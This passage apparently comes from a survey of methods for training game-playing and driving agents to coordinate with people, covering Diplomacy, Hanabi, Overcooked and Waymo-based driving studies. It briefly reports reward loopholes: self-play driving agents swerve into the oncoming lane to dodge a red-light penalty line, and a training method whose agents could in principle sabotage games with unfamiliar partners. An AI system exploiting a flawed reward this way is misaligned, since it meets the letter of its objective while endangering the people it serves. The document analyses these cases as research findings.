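The choice of direction may matter less than these differences suggest. Jacob and colleagues point out that the standard tree search for chess and Go already includes an approximate KL(τ‖π) penalty when a cloned policy guides it. They used KL(π‖τ) for Diplomacy because it was easier to analyse and implement, and did not find the exact form critical. Driving researchers have used both directions. *SPACeR* (2025) penalises KL(π‖τ), with an anchor that receives the state of the whole scene while each car's policy receives only its own observations.

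## Does staying close to human play help, and how much human data does it take?

Agents trained to earn reward while staying close to human play did well with people in both Diplomacy and Hanabi. In Diplomacy they clearly beat an agent trained by pure self-play. Researchers did not collect enough matches in either game to show that these agents beat an ordinary best response to a clone. In simulated driving, an agent caused two-thirds fewer collisions when its training included 30 minutes of human data. The tests used recorded traffic, and the training also used thousands of recorded scenes as starting points.

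### A Diplomacy tournament with 62 people

In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues entered four agents in a no-press Diplomacy tournament. Two were versions of Diplodocus, trained with DiL-piKL, the search method that draws a new λ for each simulated player. Diplodocus-Low trained with λ values of 0.0001 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-High with 0.01 and 0.1. The third, BRBot, was a best response to the clone. It trained in the same way, except that one player ignored the penalty and the other six played almost exactly like the clone. The fourth, DORA, trained by self-play with no human data.

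Each agent played 50 games, each time as the only agent against six people. The 62 participants came from Diplomacy mailing lists and a website for the game, and ranged from beginners to experts. They knew that every game included an agent but not which player it was. The researchers paid them by the hour to give them less reason to collude. After a certain point, games ended at random, with odds the players knew. The contractor who ran the tournament ended roughly the first 80 games earlier than planned.

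Bakhtin and colleagues also tested the agents without people, in games where all seven players were programs drawn at random from a pool. The margins in the table are one standard error. The ranks come from Elo ratings, which adjust for the strength of a player's opponents and, in this version, for the country the player started with. The ranking covers the 43 players, both people and programs, who played at least five games.

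| Agent | Average score with people | Rank among 43 players | Average score among programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4 | 1 | 28% ± 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4 | 3 | 29% ± 1 |
| BRBot (best response to a clone) | 23% ± 4 | 6 | 18% ± 1 |
| DORA (pure self-play) | 13% ± 3 | 32 | 13% ± 1 |

The tournament results do not reliably rank the top three agents. Diplodocus-High led BRBot by 4 points, but the standard error of that difference is about 5.7 points. Its lead over DORA was 14 points, with a standard error of 5, which is much harder to attribute to chance. Bakhtin and colleagues also caution that the results do not prove Diplodocus is better than the best human players. The person ranked second averaged 25 per cent over 13 games, and another averaged 22 per cent over 57.

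DORA did about as well as a typical participant, with a 13 per cent share against an average of 14.5 per cent for the six people in its games. An agent trained by the same method had beaten top players in the two-player version of the game, but with six people DORA scored roughly half as much as the agents trained with human data.

In the games among programs, which had much smaller margins of error, Diplodocus was well ahead of BRBot. One likely reason is that BRBot had trained only with players that behaved like the clone, while many programs in the pool played better than the clone. The next-best agent after Diplodocus, which scored 20 per cent, had trained by self-play from a human starting point, with its candidate moves limited to those proposed by a fixed human policy. These results support the tournament ranking, but doing well against programs may require different qualities from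 doing well against people.

Three expert players also judged the tournament games without knowing which agent was which. All three picked a version of Diplodocus both as the strongest agent and as the one they would most like to cooperate with, though they disagreed about which version was strongest.

Bakhtin and colleagues tested whether agents had to give up strength to play like humans. During training, they measured each agent's score against six copies of HedgeBot, a search agent built on human data, and how often its most probable move matched the human's in about 630 games that the clone had not learned from. Diplodocus-High's score rose substantially while its predictions stayed accurate. DORA did far worse on both measures, and so did a self-play agent that started from human play but had no penalty. In Diplomacy, at least, an agent trained with the penalty could become stronger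 and still play like a human.

### Hanabi experts as rivals and as partners

Hu and colleagues' 2022 Hanabi agent, piKL3, uses the penalty in three steps. The first produces a model of human players at several skill levels, the second trains a best response to that model, and the third adds a search during play that overrides disastrous moves. The original clone learned from about 240,000 unfiltered two-player games on BoardGameArena, an online games site. These games averaged 15.88 points. For the first step, the researchers generated another 250,000 games by regularised search, which took 500 graphics processors 42 hours.

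They compared it with an ordinary best response to the clone, with no penalty. This agent averaged 23.19 points with the clone, although the clone averaged only 19.72 with a copy of itself. Hu and colleagues suspect the agent scored so high because it had learned to exploit flaws in the clone, which would not help it with people.

In the first experiment, 56 people of varying skill each played one game with piKL3, one with the ordinary best response and one with a human expert, in random order. The experts had each played Hanabi for more than 500 hours. Players could not chat, the site gave everyone a random username, and the agents paused before moving so that their speed would not reveal that they were agents. The table shows the average scores, with one standard error for the whole group.

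| Participants, by their own estimate of skill | With a human expert | With the ordinary best response | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (56) | 14.54 ± 1.47 | 16.73 ± 1.27 | 17.18 ± 1.28 |
| Newcomers (2) | 0 | 0 | 10.00 |
| Beginners (17) | 9.12 | 14.82 | 14.47 |
| Intermediate players (23) | 14.57 | 19.48 | 18.52 |
| Experts (14) | 23.14 | 16.93 | 19.29 |

Both agents averaged higher scores than the human experts, but their lead is uncertain because a few games with a score of 0 can change an average substantially. If the scores are treated as independent, piKL3's lead over the experts is about 1.4 standard errors. Its lead over the ordinary best response is negligible, and the ordinary best response did slightly better with beginners and intermediate players.

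Experts paired with other experts averaged 23.14, well above their scores with either agent, while beginners paired with experts averaged only 9.12. The experts probably gave hints that relied on conventions the beginners did not know. Hu and colleagues explain that the expert community has settled on a few well-known sets of conventions and mostly plays on other sites. The clone had therefore learned the habits of ordinary BoardGameArena users. An agent trained to stay close to human play stays close to the people in its data, so it may need different data to suit a different group.

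The second experiment paired the two agents with experts. Each expert alternated between the agents for up to 20 games, knew which agent was which, and earned 60 cents per point. piKL3 averaged 22.23 points over 113 games and reached the maximum of 25 in 32 per cent of them. The ordinary best response averaged 21.21 points over 111 games and reached the maximum in 23 per cent.

These differences are suggestive at best. Hu and colleagues report p = 0.097 for the average score and p = 0.058 for the share of perfect games. Those values match one-sided tests, which count only differences in the expected direction. Two-sided tests would give about 0.19 and 0.11. The experts could also learn an agent's habits from one game to the next, so the result applies to repeated play rather than a first encounter. The researchers lacked the resources to test the three steps separately, so nobody knows which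 ones helped.

The two games provide good evidence that human data helps, but weak evidence that adding the penalty improves much on a best response to a clone. Neither experiment varied the amount of data. piKL3 needed a great deal of it, which Hu and colleagues call the method's main limitation.

### The first driving study with 30 minutes of data

Driving researchers began with much less data. In 2024, Cornelisse and Vinitsky trained a clone on 200 nine-second scenes, or 30 minutes of driving. They then trained a policy by self-play in the same scenes, with a small penalty for departing from the clone. When this policy drove every car in those scenes, 93 per cent of cars reached their goals and 3 per cent collided. Ordinary self-play did almost as well, with 4 per cent colliding, because each policy was driving among copies of itself.

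The difference appeared in 10,000 new scenes, where the policy drove one car and the others repeated the paths of real vehicles.

| Policy | Reached its goal | Collided | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 44.0% | 14.4% | 19.1% |
| Self-play without a penalty | 67.4% | 27.3% | 7.0% |
| Self-play with a penalty | 76.3% | 14.7% | 9.3% |

The penalty nearly halved the collision rate. The clone collided about as rarely as the regularised policy, but it left the road twice as often and reached far fewer goals. The ordinary self-play policy collided in 40 to 65 per cent of cases where a car's path crossed those of other vehicles in the training scenes, while the regularised policy's collision rate changed little with the number of crossings. More than 70 per cent of the recorded paths crossed no other path, so averages over all cars understate the benefit.

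The clone also did not have to be good. When Cornelisse and Vinitsky replayed the human actions they had inferred from the recordings, errors in the data sent cars off the road more than 12 per cent of the time. The regularised policy left the road only 2 to 4 per cent of the time in the training scenes, so the reward had corrected much of the error in the data. Still, a collision rate of nearly 15 per cent is very high. The simulator was slow, and five days of training covered only 140 million steps.

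### How much driving data is enough?

By 2026, a faster simulator let Cornelisse and colleagues train for 20 billion steps in 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. They knew of no earlier study measuring how much human data this kind of training needs, so they trained separate clones on 10 minutes, 30 minutes, 3 hours and 30 hours of human driving, and used each as the anchor policy for a new round of self-play. They call the method "spiced self-play" because a little human data changes the whole result.

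For comparison, they used SMART, an imitation model that predicts each car's next movement much as a language model predicts the next word. They trained versions of SMART on the same small datasets, and also tested a version that other researchers had trained on the full Waymo dataset of 500,000 scenes, which holds 52 days of driving, counting one car per scene.

The test used 10,000 new scenes with replayed human traffic. A trip counted as safe if the car reached its goal without colliding or leaving the road.

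| Human driving data | Regularised self-play: at-fault collisions | Regularised self-play: all collisions | Regularised self-play: left the road | Regularised self-play: safe trips | SMART: at-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pure self-play) | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 96.7% | – |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 94.1% | 25.0% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 96.8% | 12.5% |
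| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% | 6.9% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 97.6% | 3.3% |
| 52 days | – | – | – | – | 1.6% |

With 30 minutes to 3 hours of data, the regularised policy caused about a third as many collisions as pure self-play and fewer than half as many as SMART with 52 days of data. Ten minutes was too little, because total collisions rose even though at-fault collisions fell. Beyond 3 hours, more data made no clear difference to at-fault collisions, given margins of error of 0.2 to 0.3 points.

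However, regularised policies left the road about twice as often as pure self-play did, so with 30 minutes of data the share of safe trips hardly changed. The exchange is still worthwhile for coordination, because the penalty reduced collisions with other people's cars.

SMART needed far more data because it had to learn everything from recordings, including how to recover from its own mistakes. When SMART drove all the cars in a scene, 6.1 per cent collided after training on 52 days of data, compared with 0.2 per cent for the regularised policy trained on 30 minutes. Cornelisse and colleagues point out that self-play gives an agent partners that react to it and keep changing, which SMART never had in training.

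### Crash severity, pace and realism

The penalty also made crashes less severe. Cornelisse and colleagues estimated how much each at-fault collision would change the car's velocity, a standard predictor of injury. The average change fell only from 2.10 to 1.78 metres per second, but the largest fell from 14.8 to 7.4. The share of collisions above 15 miles per hour, where the risk of serious injury rises steeply, fell from 23.3 to 2.0 per cent. Pure self-play caused 213 at-fault collisions, about 50 of them above that speed, while the regularised policy caused 62, with about one above it.

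Speed is part of the explanation. The pure self-play policy finished its trips in 38 steps on average, or 3.8 seconds, while the regularised policy took 64 steps. The discount factor of 0.99 per step encourages this haste. At the start of the trip, a goal reached after 38 steps is worth 0.99³⁸ = 0.68 points, and one reached after 64 steps is worth 0.53. Human drivers do not usually try to arrive as early as physically possible.

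The penalty also kept cars closer to the human drivers' positions. Cars trained by pure self-play were off by an average of 13.3 metres along the direction of travel and 2.4 metres to the side. The penalty reduced these errors to 5.6 and 1.3 metres. In videos, the cars trained with the penalty kept longer gaps, cut in less and gave way at junctions.

A common measure of human-like driving is the realism score from the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a public competition. It compares the distribution of features such as speed, acceleration and distance to other road users with their distribution in the recordings. Pure self-play scored 0.680, the regularised policy scored 0.725 with 30 minutes of data, and SMART scored 0.755 with 52 days. SMART was the most human-like of the three by this measure, but it caused more than twice as many collisions as the regularised policy and completed only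 65 per cent of its trips safely. A model can closely match the usual spread of speeds and distances and still make the rare error that causes a crash.

More than 30 minutes of data did not raise the regularised policy's realism score. Cornelisse and colleagues suspect that the quality of the anchor limited it. *SPACeR* (October 2025) gives some reason to doubt this. With a large imitation model trained on Waymo data as the anchor, its policy scored 0.741, compared with 0.710 for pure self-play and 0.766 for the best imitation model. With a much smaller anchor, which itself scored only 0.636, the policy still scored 0.732.

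*SPACeR* also tested a version of the 2024 method with a simpler clone as the anchor, and it scored 0.716, barely above pure self-play. The anchor's design may therefore matter more than its accuracy. The two studies used different simulators and sets of actions, so their scores are not directly comparable. In the main *SPACeR* experiments, pedestrians and cyclists followed their recorded paths during training. Cornelisse and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to tell how much of the benefit came from the anchor rather than the recorded people.

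### What the 30 minutes leaves out

The 30 minutes counts only the examples of how a person drove. Cornelisse and colleagues also used up to 50,000 recorded scenes to set up the simulation. Each scene provided a road layout, the starting positions and speeds of the road users, and a destination for each of them, which was where they ended up in the recording. At nine seconds each, 50,000 scenes amount to 125 hours of recordings. The policy was not trained on how people drove between the start and the destination in these scenes, but it did practise in real traffic situations.

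The number of scenes mattered more than the amount of human driving. The researchers picked out the 200 test scenes in which the car's path crossed the most other paths, and measured at-fault collisions with replayed traffic:

| Scenes used for self-play | No human driving data | 30 minutes of human driving data |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46.2% | 34.6% |
| 100 | 29.9% | 18.0% |
| 1,000 | 7.6% | 5.9% |
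| 10,000 | 4.1% | 2.4% |
| 50,000 | 4.9% | 2.6% |

Increasing the number of scenes from 10 to 10,000 cut collisions by more than 90%, with or without human driving data. Adding 30 minutes of that data removed nearly half of the remaining collisions. A developer with 30 minutes of driving data but only a few road layouts could not expect to match the published results. Cornelisse and colleagues argue that layouts and starting positions are much easier to collect than demonstrations, which is a fair defence of the method but not of quoting the 30-minute figure alone.

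### Harder scenes and drivers that react

Collision rates in these 200 busy scenes were several times higher than in ordinary ones. The table compares policies trained on 50,000 scenes. In the second column, the other cars followed the Intelligent Driver Model instead of recordings. This model is a formula that makes a car keep a safe gap behind the one in front.

| Policy | At-fault collisions, replayed traffic | At-fault collisions, rule-based traffic | Safe trips, replayed traffic |
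|---|---|---|---|
| Pure self-play | 4.9% | 3.8% | 90.8% |
| Regularised, 30 minutes | 2.6% | 2.8% | 93.1% |
| Regularised, 3 hours | 2.8% | 3.6% | 93.5% |
| Regularised, 30 hours | 2.1% | 2.2% | 94.9% |
| SMART, 52 days | 2.7% | not tested | 43.3% |

Cornelisse and colleagues write that the regularised policies' lead over SMART, a large imitation model, is the same in scenes where the car has to coordinate with many others as in ordinary scenes. This is true of safe trips, but the lead largely disappears for at-fault collisions, where SMART did about as well as the policies trained with 30 minutes or 3 hours of data.

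The advantage over pure self-play also shrinks with rule-based traffic. It is 0.2 points with 3 hours of data, well within the margin of error, and 1 point with 30 minutes. Rule-based cars are not human drivers, but they slow down for the car ahead, which replayed cars do not. Some of the benefit in the main test may therefore come from fitting in with traffic that cannot adjust.

Policies trained directly among replayed cars had at-fault collision rates of 0.2 to 0.3 per cent in the replay test, lower than any regularised self-play policy. They collided more when they drove among copies of themselves. An agent can therefore do very well in the replay test by learning to avoid cars that never respond, which is only part of what driving with people requires. None of these policies has driven among real people.

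### Hand-written rewards instead of human data

The rival approach is to describe good driving in the reward. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues trained the largest example, GIGAFLOW, on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving with no human data (*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, 2025). The training covered about 9,500 years of driving and took less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors.

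The reward covers reaching the goal, avoiding collisions, staying centred in the lane and aligned with it, obeying red lights and stop signs, and avoiding harsh acceleration. Each simulated driver gets its own random weights for these terms. One may be cautious, another may run red lights, and a few will drive against the traffic. Each driver is given its own weights but not the others', so it has to handle drivers whose behaviour it cannot predict. At test time the developers can choose a careful driving style by setting the weights.

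GIGAFLOW beat the best specialised systems on three driving benchmarks without training on any of them. On one benchmark, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes from Waymo recordings. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined all 187 and judged that GIGAFLOW was at fault and could have avoided the collision in only five. When GIGAFLOW drove every car with safety as the priority, it averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents.

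These results are strong evidence of safe driving but weaker evidence of coordination with people. The long-distance figure comes from self-play. In the benchmarks, rule-based programs controlled the other vehicles. Those in the Waymo scenes followed real drivers' routes, but a formula set their speed. GIGAFLOW's realism score was 0.62, higher than those of some imitation models but lower than those in the later studies, which used different set-ups. Cornelisse and colleagues count nine reward terms that GIGAFLOW's designers had to tune individually, compared with three terms in their own reward.

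A recent attempt to repeat the approach shows that a policy can break a convention that its reward leaves out. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained similar but much smaller policies on a map of Tartu in Estonia, where they hope to use them on real roads. They set up 63 situations in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road would collide if neither slowed down. The policy drove both cars, and they never collided. But in 59 per cent of cases the car on the main road gave way, the reverse of the traffic rule.

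The policy was not rewarded for giving way at the line painted across the side road. When Sisask and colleagues hid the line, the cars behaved differently in only one of the 63 situations. Copies of the policy could evidently settle who went first from their speeds and positions. A human driver on the main road would expect a car on the side road to wait, and a human driver on the side road might be confused when the car on the main road stopped. The policy's perfect record in self-play does not reflect these conflicts with human expectations.

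Even a rule that is in the reward may not produce the intended behaviour. Sisask and colleagues penalised cars for crossing the stop line at a red light, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction. Some cars learned to swing into the oncoming lane and drive round it. This manoeuvre accounted for about 16 per cent of the red-light violations they inspected. Their policies also scored far below GIGAFLOW on the shared driving benchmark in the CARLA simulator, where GIGAFLOW ran very few red lights. They cannot explain the difference, since as far as they know GIGAFLOW's traffic lights and the penalty for running them were very similar to their own.

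Both teams see a role for human data. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues suggest that adding recorded driving could make policies more robust and help them transfer to real roads. Sisask and colleagues cannot reward a car for giving way properly, because they have not found a general way to compute whether it has done so. A policy trained to imitate people can learn this behaviour from examples without anyone defining it.

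Some researchers still train agents without human demonstrations. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) uses no human trajectories in training and reports the best results so far on HUGSIM, a simulation benchmark for systems that drive from camera images. *SHRED* (2026) trains cars, pedestrians and cyclists together by self-play, with separate rewards for each.

### Why can so little data be enough?

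In the driving studies, the policy learned to steer, avoid obstacles and reach its goal through twenty billion steps of trial and error, so the human data only had to influence which of many successful ways of driving it learned. The clone trained on 30 minutes of human data completed only 37 per cent of trips safely when it drove among replayed cars, while the policy anchored to that clone completed 97 per cent.

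Thirty minutes of driving contains 18,000 recorded steps, and almost every one gives some information about how fast people drive and how much room they leave. A clone can therefore learn these habits roughly from a small sample, even if it handles junctions badly. Habits that matter only in unusual situations would need more data, which may be why the busiest scenes still caused problems.

Cornelisse and colleagues considered another explanation, which is that Waymo's recordings are so alike that a small sample contains nearly everything. They trained SMART on the same small samples partly to check this, and it did badly, so 30 minutes is not enough to learn driving by imitation alone. It could still be enough to learn the style of these drivers. The demonstrations all come from trained drivers in Waymo's cars, and the test scenes come from the same dataset. Drivers in another country may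 keep different distances or give way differently, and an anchor from American roads would then pull the policy towards the wrong habits.

The driving figure does not apply to every task. In Hanabi, conventions such as the finesse are rare in the recorded games, so a small sample contains few examples of them. Reward cannot make up for the missing examples as it does in driving, because it does not favour human conventions over private ones. The amount of data an agent needs therefore probably depends on how often the relevant conventions appear and how much of the task it can learn from reward alone. Cornelisse and colleagues say that no one can yet predict that amount before collecting the data.

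## Can an agent learn to work with people without human data?

In Overcooked, an agent trained only with other programs has scored higher with people than an agent trained with a model that imitates people. In Hanabi, agents trained without human data can play almost perfectly with agents from other training runs. But they score much lower with human proxies, and only about 5 points out of 25 with a program that follows a convention system human players use.

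Some of these methods stop training from settling on an arbitrary convention, so that separate runs produce the same policy. Others train the agent with many different partners, so that it learns to adapt to whichever partner it meets.

### Other-Play: changing the labels

Hu and colleagues built Other-Play around the symmetries of a game. A symmetry is a way of relabelling situations and actions that leaves the rules and rewards unchanged. In Hanabi the five colours are interchangeable, so there are 120 ways to reorder them. In each training game, each player sees the colours in its own random order. One player's red hint may reach the other as a green hint, so the pair gains nothing from a private rule such as "red means discard your oldest card". The agent maximises:

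J_OP(π₁, π₂) = E[ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ]

Here φ is a symmetry chosen at random, and φ(π₂) is the partner's policy with its labels changed.

In the earlier game with choices A, B and C, swapping A and B changes no rewards. An agent that always picks A therefore meets a partner that picks A in half the training games and B in the other half, and averages 0.5. Always picking C earns 0.9, so Other-Play selects C. People in that example also favour C, so the agent earns 0.72 with a person even though it has seen no human data.

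In Hanabi, the self-play method that Hu and colleagues started from scored 23.97 with its training partner and 2.52 in cross-play, where it was paired with agents from other training runs. Other-Play raised the cross-play score to 15.32. Also training the network to predict which cards were playable or safe to discard raised it to 22.07, the highest cross-play score. Adding the prediction task without Other-Play gave 17.65, so the task accounts for much of the improvement.

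The test with people involved 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. For each of 20 shuffles of the deck, one person played with the Other-Play agent and another with a self-play agent. Other-Play scored higher on 15 shuffles, tied on two and scored lower on three. Teams with the Other-Play agent lost all three lives in 45 per cent of games, compared with 85 per cent for teams with the self-play agent.

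Other-Play has two main limits. The designer has to know the game's symmetries, which are hard to compute, and some arbitrary conventions survive relabelling. For example, a rule that any colour hint means "play your fifth card" works however the colours are relabelled, and one of the trained agents used this rule. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* gives another example, in which two players try to match their choices twice. After a match in the first round, they can both repeat their choice or both switch. Either rule is optimal under Other-Play, but a player who repeats will fail to match one who switches.

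### Off-belief learning: starting from literal meaning

A player who receives a hint in Hanabi can work out what it reveals with Bayes' rule:

P(cards | hint) ∝ P(hint | cards) × P(cards)

P(cards) is how likely a set of cards was before the hint, and P(hint | cards) is how likely the partner was to give this hint if the player held those cards. Conventions affect P(hint | cards) because it depends on the partner's policy.

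Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, control that quantity directly. At level 1, the agent interprets past actions as though the partner had chosen them at random. A random partner is no more likely to point out a playable card than a useless one, so a hint conveys only its literal content. The agent also assumes that everyone will follow the agent's policy from now on. It learns to give useful hints because it expects a competent partner to act on them.

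A level 2 agent interprets past actions as though a level 1 player had chosen them, a level 3 agent as though a level 2 player had, and so on. If a third of the cards that fit a hint are playable, a level 1 agent puts the chance that its card is playable at one third. If level 1 players also give this hint 60 per cent of the time when the card is playable and 20 per cent when it is not, a level 2 agent puts the chance at (0.6 × 1/3) / (0.6 × 1/3 + 0.2 × 2/3) = 60 per cent.

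Hu and colleagues compare the method with *k-level reasoning*, where each level is a best response to the level below. In their test game, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which, gaining 10 points if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal with a light for free, pay 5 points to let Bob see the animal, or end the game for 1 point. The methods led to different results:

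- Self-play agents used the light. Pairs from separate runs gained 10 points about half the time and lost 10 the rest of the time.
- At level 1 of k-level reasoning, Alice ended the game, because she expected Bob to guess at random whatever he saw.
- At level 1 of off-belief learning, Alice paid to show Bob the animal, and the pair earned 5 points whichever runs they came from.

Hu and colleagues prove that off-belief learning has only one solution for a given starting policy and a given amount of randomness in the agent's choices. In Hanabi, they also paired their agents with a clone of people who played on an online board game site:

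| Agent | Self-play score | Cross-play score | Score with the human clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| K-level reasoning | 16.97 | 17.17 | 13.03 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Level 1 teams average almost 21 points without any conventions. Other-Play has a higher cross-play score than level 1 but does worse with the clone, scoring 8.55. That score is not comparable with the 15.75 it averaged with the board game club, because the club games kept the points a team had scored before losing its third life.

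K-level reasoning also did fairly well with the human-like clone. An earlier attempt in the Other-Play paper had reached only about 2 points in cross-play after five levels, but in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) got competitive results by training all the levels at the same time.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that off-belief learning misses some of what people do. Human players choose their discards to be as predictable as possible, and they adapt to each other and form new conventions during a game.

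### High-entropy training

The *entropy* of a policy measures how evenly it spreads its choices:

H(π) = − Σ π(a)·log π(a)

It is zero when the agent always takes the same action and highest when all actions are equally likely. Many reinforcement learning algorithms add a small bonus, α·H(π), to keep the agent trying new actions. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, found that a much larger bonus can make separate runs agree. (A Dec-POMDP is a cooperative game in which each player may see only part of the situation.)

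The bonus works like the KL penalty described earlier, except that it pulls the policy toward random play instead of human play. When training converges, π(a) is proportional to exp(Q(a)/α).

Forkel and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two players each choose one of three options. Both get 2 if they match on the first or the second option, and both lose 2 if one picks the first and the other the second. If either player picks the third option, both get 1. Agents trained together by ordinary self-play learn to match on the first or second option. Agents from many runs average 0 when paired with one another, since half the pairings gain 2 and half lose 2.

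With α = 1.2, the formula has each player pick the third option 44 per cent of the time and each of the others 28 per cent. With such a partner, the third option earns 1, while the others average 0.44. After training, the researchers remove the randomness, so the agent always takes its most probable action, the third option. This earns 1 with an agent from any run.

Forkel and colleagues prove that every such game has a value of α above which an idealised form of training, with exact calculations and infinitely small steps, reaches the same policy from any starting point. They narrowed the proof to this idealised case after finding a mistake in it. The evidence for real neural networks comes from experiments. In two-player Hanabi, raising α from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the cross-play score from 15.45 to 24.45 and barely changed the self-play score. With three players, the cross-play score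 rose from 3.57 to 24.28. One run of the two-player method took more than 40 hours on a single graphics processor, compared with more than 240 hours for six levels of off-belief learning.

The method fails when cooperation requires near-perfect reliability. In another version of the cat-and-dog game, Alice loses 3 points if she shows Bob the animal. If Bob always makes a guess, showing him the animal is better than ending the game as long as he is right more than 70 per cent of the time. If she loses 8 points instead, he has to be right more than 95 per cent of the time. With enough entropy to prevent arbitrary signals, Bob makes too many random mistakes, so Alice learns to end the game for 1 point when a reliable pair could earn 2. Forkel and colleagues found a similar problem in Yokai, a cooperative card game. Separate runs agreed only when α was so high that the agents could no longer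 learn to play well.

### Fictitious Co-Play: training with varied partners

A person may use any of several workable conventions, so an agent with one fixed way of playing can still be a poor partner. Strouse and colleagues trained an agent to adapt, using a method called *Fictitious Co-Play*:

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play, and save a copy of each before training, halfway to its final reward and at the end.
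2. Freeze these 96 partners and train a new agent as a best response to the whole pool.

The separate runs supply different conventions, such as walking clockwise or anticlockwise round Coordination Ring. The early copies stand in for less skilled players. Since the partners are frozen, the new agent has to do all the adapting.

The agent did much worse when Strouse and colleagues trained it with only the finished partners, leaving out the weak ones. The average number of soups the pair delivered per game fell from 10.6 to 4.7 with a human proxy as the partner, and from 8.6 to 1.0 with an untrained partner. Increasing the pool from four trained agents to 32 raised average deliveries with the proxy from 8.4 to 10.6, but increasing it to 128 raised them only to 10.8. The researchers chose the pool size partly from these results, so human data influenced the design even though the agent never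 trained on it.

### The study with 114 people

Strouse and colleagues then recruited 114 people online. Each played 20 one-minute games across the five Overcooked kitchens, with their partners in random order, and earned 10 cents per soup. After every second game, they said which of their last two partners they preferred. Every comparison favoured Fictitious Co-Play:

| Fictitious Co-Play compared with | Soups delivered with people | People's preference |
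|---|---|---|
| Self-play | p < 0.001 | p < 0.001 |
| A population of 32 agents trained together | p < 0.001 | p = 0.011 |
| A best response to a human clone | p < 0.001 | p = 0.047 |
| Fictitious Co-Play without early copies | p < 0.001 | p = 0.003 |

This result is the main challenge to the view that an agent needs human data to work well with people. The agent's behaviour suggests why it succeeded. In kitchens with two pots, it used one pot 55.5 per cent of the time, a nearly even split like that of the human players, while the other agents strongly favoured one pot. The agent also moved more than the others in every kitchen except Forced Coordination, which suggests that it and its partner blocked each other less.

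The evidence about which agent people prefer is weaker than the evidence about scores. Strouse and colleagues describe a strong preference for their agent over all the others, but the preference for it over the agent trained with human data would not be statistically significant after a standard correction for four comparisons. Human data may also improve an agent in ways the score does not measure. People delivered about as many soups with the population-trained agent as with the best response to a clone, but they clearly preferred the best response (p = 0.003).

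The agent trained with human data was also a fairly weak comparison. Strouse and colleagues recorded only five games per kitchen and used half the data to train the human clone it practised with, whereas Carroll and colleagues had kept 12 to 17 games per kitchen. The study shows that a large, varied pool of programs can be a better training partner than one clone made from very little data. Strouse and colleagues did not test whether adding good human data would improve the pool, although they suggest combining the two.

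They also warn that their method may produce poor partners when a task's reward does not reflect how people approach it, and that complex games may need an unrealistically large pool of training partners.

### Creating diversity on purpose

Separate self-play runs may differ only in trivial ways, so later methods deliberately train different partners. CoMeDi, which Sarkar and colleagues proposed in 2023, trains a series of conventions, each of which must score well with itself and badly with those already found. An agent could meet this goal by sabotaging the game whenever it recognises an unfamiliar partner. To prevent this, CoMeDi also starts some games from situations that arose with other partners and rewards the agent for cooperating from there.

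GAMMA, a 2024 method, trains a generative model on recordings of games. The model represents each partner's strategy as a short list of numbers, and new lists produce new partners for the agent to train with.

*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) varies the training partners by penalising them for coming close to certain situations. A partner that has to avoid part of a kitchen, for example, must find another route. The method gradually stops penalising situations that the task depends on, such as picking up a plate. The main agent trains half the time with a copy of itself and half the time with one of these partners, without being told what the partner is avoiding. In Coordination Ring, the method's cross-play score was 316, compared with 166 for Fictitious Co-Play and 41 for ordinary self-play.

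Kang and colleagues also had 40 people play one game with each of seven types of agent in each of the five original kitchens. The participants did not know which agent they were playing with. The state-blocking agent had the highest score in every kitchen, the fewest collisions per delivery and the highest ratings for coordination.

These results support the claim that agents can learn to work with people in Overcooked without human data, but the comparison did not include an agent trained with a human clone. It may also understate what Fictitious Co-Play can do. Strouse and colleagues had found that weak partners were crucial to the method, but Kang and colleagues' pool contained no untrained partners because they saved the earliest copies after 10 million of the 30 million training steps.

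### Agreement among agents does not carry over to people

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Hanabi. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) tested existing agents with two kinds of human-like partner. One was the pair of human proxies that Dizdarević and colleagues built. The other was Will-Hanabi, a program from the Hanabi community that follows the basic level of the H-group conventions, which many keen players use.

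| Agent | Self-play score | Cross-play score between runs | Score with human proxies | Score with the convention program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 ± 1.54 | 3.96 ± 0.48 |
| High-entropy self-play | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 ± 0.09 | 4.41 ± 0.08 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 ± 0.16 | 5.19 ± 0.04 |
| Off-belief learning, level 6 | 24.35 | 24.32 | 14.92 ± 0.15 | 5.56 ± 0.13 |

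High-entropy training removed almost all of the gap between self-play and cross-play scores, but it did not improve the score with human proxies, which fell from 13.60 to 11.64, a drop within the margin of error. A method can therefore make agents from separate training runs coordinate with each other without making them coordinate any better with people.

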